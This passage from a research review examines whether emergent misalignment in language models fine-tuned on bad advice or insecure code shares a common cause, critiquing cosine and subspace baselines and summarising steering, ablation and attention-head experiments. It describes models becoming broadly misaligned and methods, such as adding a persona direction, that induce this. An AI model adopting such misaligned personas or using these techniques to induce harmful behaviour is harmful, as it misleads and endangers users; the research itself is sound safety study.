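|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

The direction from medical advice was closer to the direction from odd musical tastes than to the direction from the same medical advice written as code. Part of what the advice datasets share may therefore come from their conversational format.

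Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. Removing a random direction would have been a useful comparison, since removing any direction might do some damage. Still, the two directions clearly aren't interchangeable, and their cosine of about zero didn't indicate that removing the insecure-code direction would strongly affect the medical-advice model.

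In a 2025 LessWrong draft, Megasilverfist compares six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and argues that misalignment has several independent causes. Two models trained on medical advice had similar directions (a cosine of 0.853), as did the finance and sports models (0.746). But the average medical direction was 100.2 degrees from the average direction of two other models, one trained on profanity and one on malicious answers. These two groups shared only 5.6% of their variance.

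Whether 5.6% is low depends on the baseline. If each group spans two dimensions, one per model, the overlap expected by chance is 2/4,096, and 5.6% is about 114 times higher. The draft compares 5.6% with complete overlap and infers independence, but comparing it with random subspaces would suggest a connection.

The behavioural results don't fit complete independence either. Directions from the profanity and malicious models were 57–64% effective at steering the finance, sports and medical models, but directions from those three were only 12–15% effective at steering the profanity and malicious models. A symmetric measure can't predict this difference, as was also the case for the refusal categories that Sharma and colleagues compared.

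In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) built a second "persona" direction without using their evaluation data. It overlapped only modestly with their original misalignment direction, but adding it to the activations also caused broad misalignment.

### Weight updates from different harmful tasks

In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a common cause in the weights. They found that the weight updates from different harmful datasets had relatively high cosine similarity and occupied overlapping low-dimensional subspaces. Models interpolated between two of the fine-tunes remained coherent and broadly misaligned.

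Separate causes could also produce the interpolation result. If two small updates each push a model towards harmful answers, and their effects roughly add up, then applying half of each will also push it that way, even if they act through different directions. The subspace overlap also needs a comparison with benign fine-tunes, because updates from unrelated data can overlap well above chance, as Altaf found for instructions and code.

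*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 benign answers, paired in one run with their original instructions and in the other with altered instructions that weakened the model's alignment. After 25 steps, the two runs' updates to the value matrices had a cosine of 0.62, although only one run was misaligning. Both runs started from the same LoRA initialisation and trained on the same answers, which explains much of the overlap. Two harmful updates could therefore have a cosine of 0.62 without sharing anything specifically harmful.

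The researchers kept only the 5% of entries where the two updates differed most. On these entries, the misaligning update was more similar to harmful updates than the other update was, by a wider margin than on the full matrices. This is suggestive, but selecting the entries where two updates differ most tends to magnify any difference in their similarity to a third.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides better controls. It fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and, for 12 of the datasets, also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no misalignment. Subtracting each control's update from the matching harmful fine-tune's update before comparing datasets would remove much of the effect of the prompts and training procedure.

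### A persona subspace in the original model

Nadaf looked for a common cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a model represents what kind of author is writing, and that fine-tuning on bad advice in one domain shifts this representation for every domain. If so, the relevant directions should already exist in the original model.

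The method has five steps:

1. Let the model answer a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. Feed the same answer back twice, once after a prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the writer as carefully cautious.
3. Average the activations over the answer's tokens and subtract one average from the other. The tokens are identical, so the difference comes from the description of the writer.
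4. Repeat this for 12 pairs of prompts and 24 layers in one domain, and keep the four strongest directions of the resulting 288 differences.
5. Do the same in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), and compute the mean squared cosine between the subspaces for every pair of domains.

The overlap averaged 0.513 across the six pairs and ranged only from 0.479 to 0.545. The overlap expected by chance is 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the average is 657 times chance.

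As controls, Nadaf built subspaces in the same way from contrasts in writing style (such as formal against casual) and in topic.

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.801 | 1,025 |
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 582 |

An overlap of 657 times chance rules out unrelated random subspaces, but there was no reason to expect those, because all four persona subspaces come from the same network and from prompts with the same sentence frame. The style and topic contrasts also give multiples in the hundreds or more. The same overlap would be only 98 times chance in GPT-2 small, which is narrower.

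Another of Nadaf's experiments shows that a random baseline can be misleading. Nadaf compared the first training step on several datasets with the direction in weight space that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones.

| Change to the weights | Cosine with that direction |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code, framed as educational | 0.0179 |
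| First step on ordinary chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with shuffled answers | 0.0317 |
| Finished updates of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The cosine for insecure code is thousands of times the random value, but the cosine for ordinary chat is higher. The models that became misaligned have the lowest values apart from the random direction. Only the comparison between the two framings of the same code isolates the effect of intent. The difference between those framings is small, though it is positive in 69% of the groups of test questions.

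Nadaf used a stronger baseline, random adapters, when comparing the three finished models with one another. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three, the models' shifts in activations had a similarity of 0.90. Random adapters put through the same procedure scored 0.11, and the theoretical chance level is 0.014. Benign fine-tunes would be a stricter comparison because they also learn from real text.

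### Overlap with itself and containment in style

Style has the highest overlap between domains because the difference between formal and casual writing is much the same in medicine as in programming. This self-overlap measures how consistent a contrast is across domains, so it doesn't show whether persona is just a form of style, the alternative explanation Nadaf wanted to test.

Nadaf merged the four persona subspaces into one eight-dimensional core, did the same for style and for topic, and measured containment as the mean squared cosine between cores. Containment was 0.182 for persona and style, and 0.097 for persona and topic. Nadaf had decided in advance to count persona as a separate object if containment was below 0.30 and the self-overlap was more than twice as large. Both conditions held, since the self-overlap was 0.513, which is 2.8 times 0.182.

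Containment is the more relevant quantity, and Nadaf rightly doesn't rely on the random baseline to interpret it. Chance is 8/5,120, and the overlap between persona and style is 116 times that. If a large multiple of chance were enough, persona and style would also count as shared.

On average over eight directions, about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core, but the overlap is uneven across them. The eight squared cosines add up to 8 × 0.182 = 1.46, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two cosines are appreciable. If two of them make up nearly the whole total, the larger cosine must be at least about 0.85, so at least one persona direction probably lies mostly inside the style core. The average doesn't show whether that direction matters for misalignment.

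The self-overlap of 0.513 is also an average, so it could come from two directions that the domains share exactly or from four that they share partly.

### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf intervened on the persona directions at three middle layers to test whether the model uses them. The directions were fixed before any fine-tuning runs. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

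| Intervention | Without it | With persona directions | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove from activations after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Remove from the weight gradient | 26.7% | 26.6% | – |
| Add to the original model's activations | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

The first row covers 2,100 answers per condition from three training runs. The last row is for an addition 30% as long as a typical activation vector. Smaller additions caused less misalignment, and larger ones made most answers incoherent.

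These experiments give causal evidence that the overlaps can't, since a subspace could be consistent across domains and distinct from style without affecting any answer. Removing this subspace prevented misalignment from forming, and adding it was enough to cause misalignment in a model that had never seen the harmful data. But removing it after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so it isn't the only cause.

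The weight gradient result also shows low overlap with a large effect. In the published misaligned models, the persona component made up 0.3% of the weight change by Frobenius norm, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment. An update almost entirely outside the persona subspace can still change the activations within it, because activations depend on both the weights and the outputs of earlier layers.

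The random control has the same kind of weakness as the random baseline. A random four-dimensional subspace holds about 0.08% of the activations' squared length, whereas the persona directions hold much more, and removing any four directions that the model uses heavily might disrupt training. Nadaf acknowledges this but didn't run a control that removed other directions the model uses as heavily. The persona directions also had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character. It helps that misalignment remained at 0.0% when Nadaf left that direction in place. Removing the style core during training would be a natural next control, and would also test whether the stylistic part of the persona core matters.

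### What the removal also took away

The model was fine-tuned to give reckless financial advice, and it did so in 90.2% of its scored answers without the intervention and in none with it. Nadaf had required this narrow behaviour to stay within five points of the original, so the intervention failed by that standard.

This makes the fall to 0.0% harder to interpret. The intervention may have blocked a structure that spreads misalignment from one domain to others, or it may have stopped the model from learning to play a bad character at all. A harmless fine-tune kept its trained behaviour under the same removal, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour on the same alignment scale as misalignment. Anything that makes answers more aligned will therefore preserve good advice and eliminate bad advice.

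Drake and Eberstadt's results partly address this problem. According to Nadaf's account of their work, removing a persona direction throughout LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept its narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction lowered the rate only to 4.4%. Writing insecure code is easier to separate from a harmful character than giving reckless advice is, so it may not be possible to separate the two for every dataset.

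They also found that blocking the direction sometimes increases misalignment. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. This raised misalignment from about 19% to about 28%, and from about 24% to about 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting random directions had no such effect. Unlike a projection, subtracting a fixed vector can push the activations past zero along the direction, and training may then compensate.

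The training method also affects how often misalignment appears. When the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on the same insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA training, but only 0.3% were after full fine-tuning. A direction shared by LoRA fine-tunes may therefore not appear after other kinds of training.

All of Nadaf's own measurements come from one model with LoRA training. The original contrast between insecure and educational code didn't appear in that model's judged answers. The insecure-code runs gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational runs gave 4.5 to 8.0%. The directions come from an instruction-tuned model, so pre-training may not have created them.

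### Shared attention heads and shared features

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common components instead of common directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the medical, financial and sports datasets. For each fine-tuned model, they copied the output of each of 368 attention heads into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models.

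Three random sets of five heads would have 0.0009 heads in common on average, but this is again a weak baseline. The researchers measured the direction at layer 23, and all the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, where a head's output passes through the fewest layers before the measurement. Benign fine-tunes might also act through these heads, and ranking the heads in a benign model would test this.

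The replacement experiment is more informative. The researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model, and compared this with doing the same for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
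| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir copied them from one fine-tuned model to another, they recovered 59 to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for fixed misaligned answers. This is evidence that models fine-tuned on the three advice datasets share a mechanism, but the tests used only nine prompts, and every answer pair came from the medical model.

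*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a looser similarity across four models and three datasets. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that a researcher can try to describe. In all four models, misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those related to refusal and empathy. The researchers sorted the features into these categories by hand, and agreement on such broad categories doesn't show that the models use the same mechanism.

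### Shifts on training and evaluation prompts

Misalignment could also spread without a persona, if fine-tuning changes the activations for unrelated prompts much as it does for the training prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this on two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They recorded how fine-tuning shifted the activations on each prompt before the model began to answer. They then tried to reconstruct the shift on each evaluation prompt from the average shift on the training prompts and the main directions in which the training shifts varied.

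With 128 directions, the rebuilt and actual shifts had a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token of the prompt. Some of this could come from the average shift alone. If fine-tuning adds the same vector for every prompt, and that vector makes up half of each shift's squared length, the cosine would be 0.71 without any of the 128 directions. But the measured cosine rose steadily with the number of directions, so the average shift doesn't explain all of the agreement.

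Zhang and colleagues also found that they could rebuild an evaluation prompt's shift better if the prompt's activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. At layer 32, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well they could rebuild the shifts, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. At the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%.

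Li and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the best layer, both of which strengthen the correlation. In a separate comparison of four models, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code but only −0.08 when a system prompt told the original models to be evil. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't simply a switch to a general evil persona.

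Neither pattern excludes a shared persona direction, because fine-tuning could move activations along it by different amounts for different prompts. The shifts Zhang and colleagues found may also not be specific to misalignment. Harmless fine-tuning could shift activations on training and evaluation prompts in similar ways, and their random directions don't control for that.
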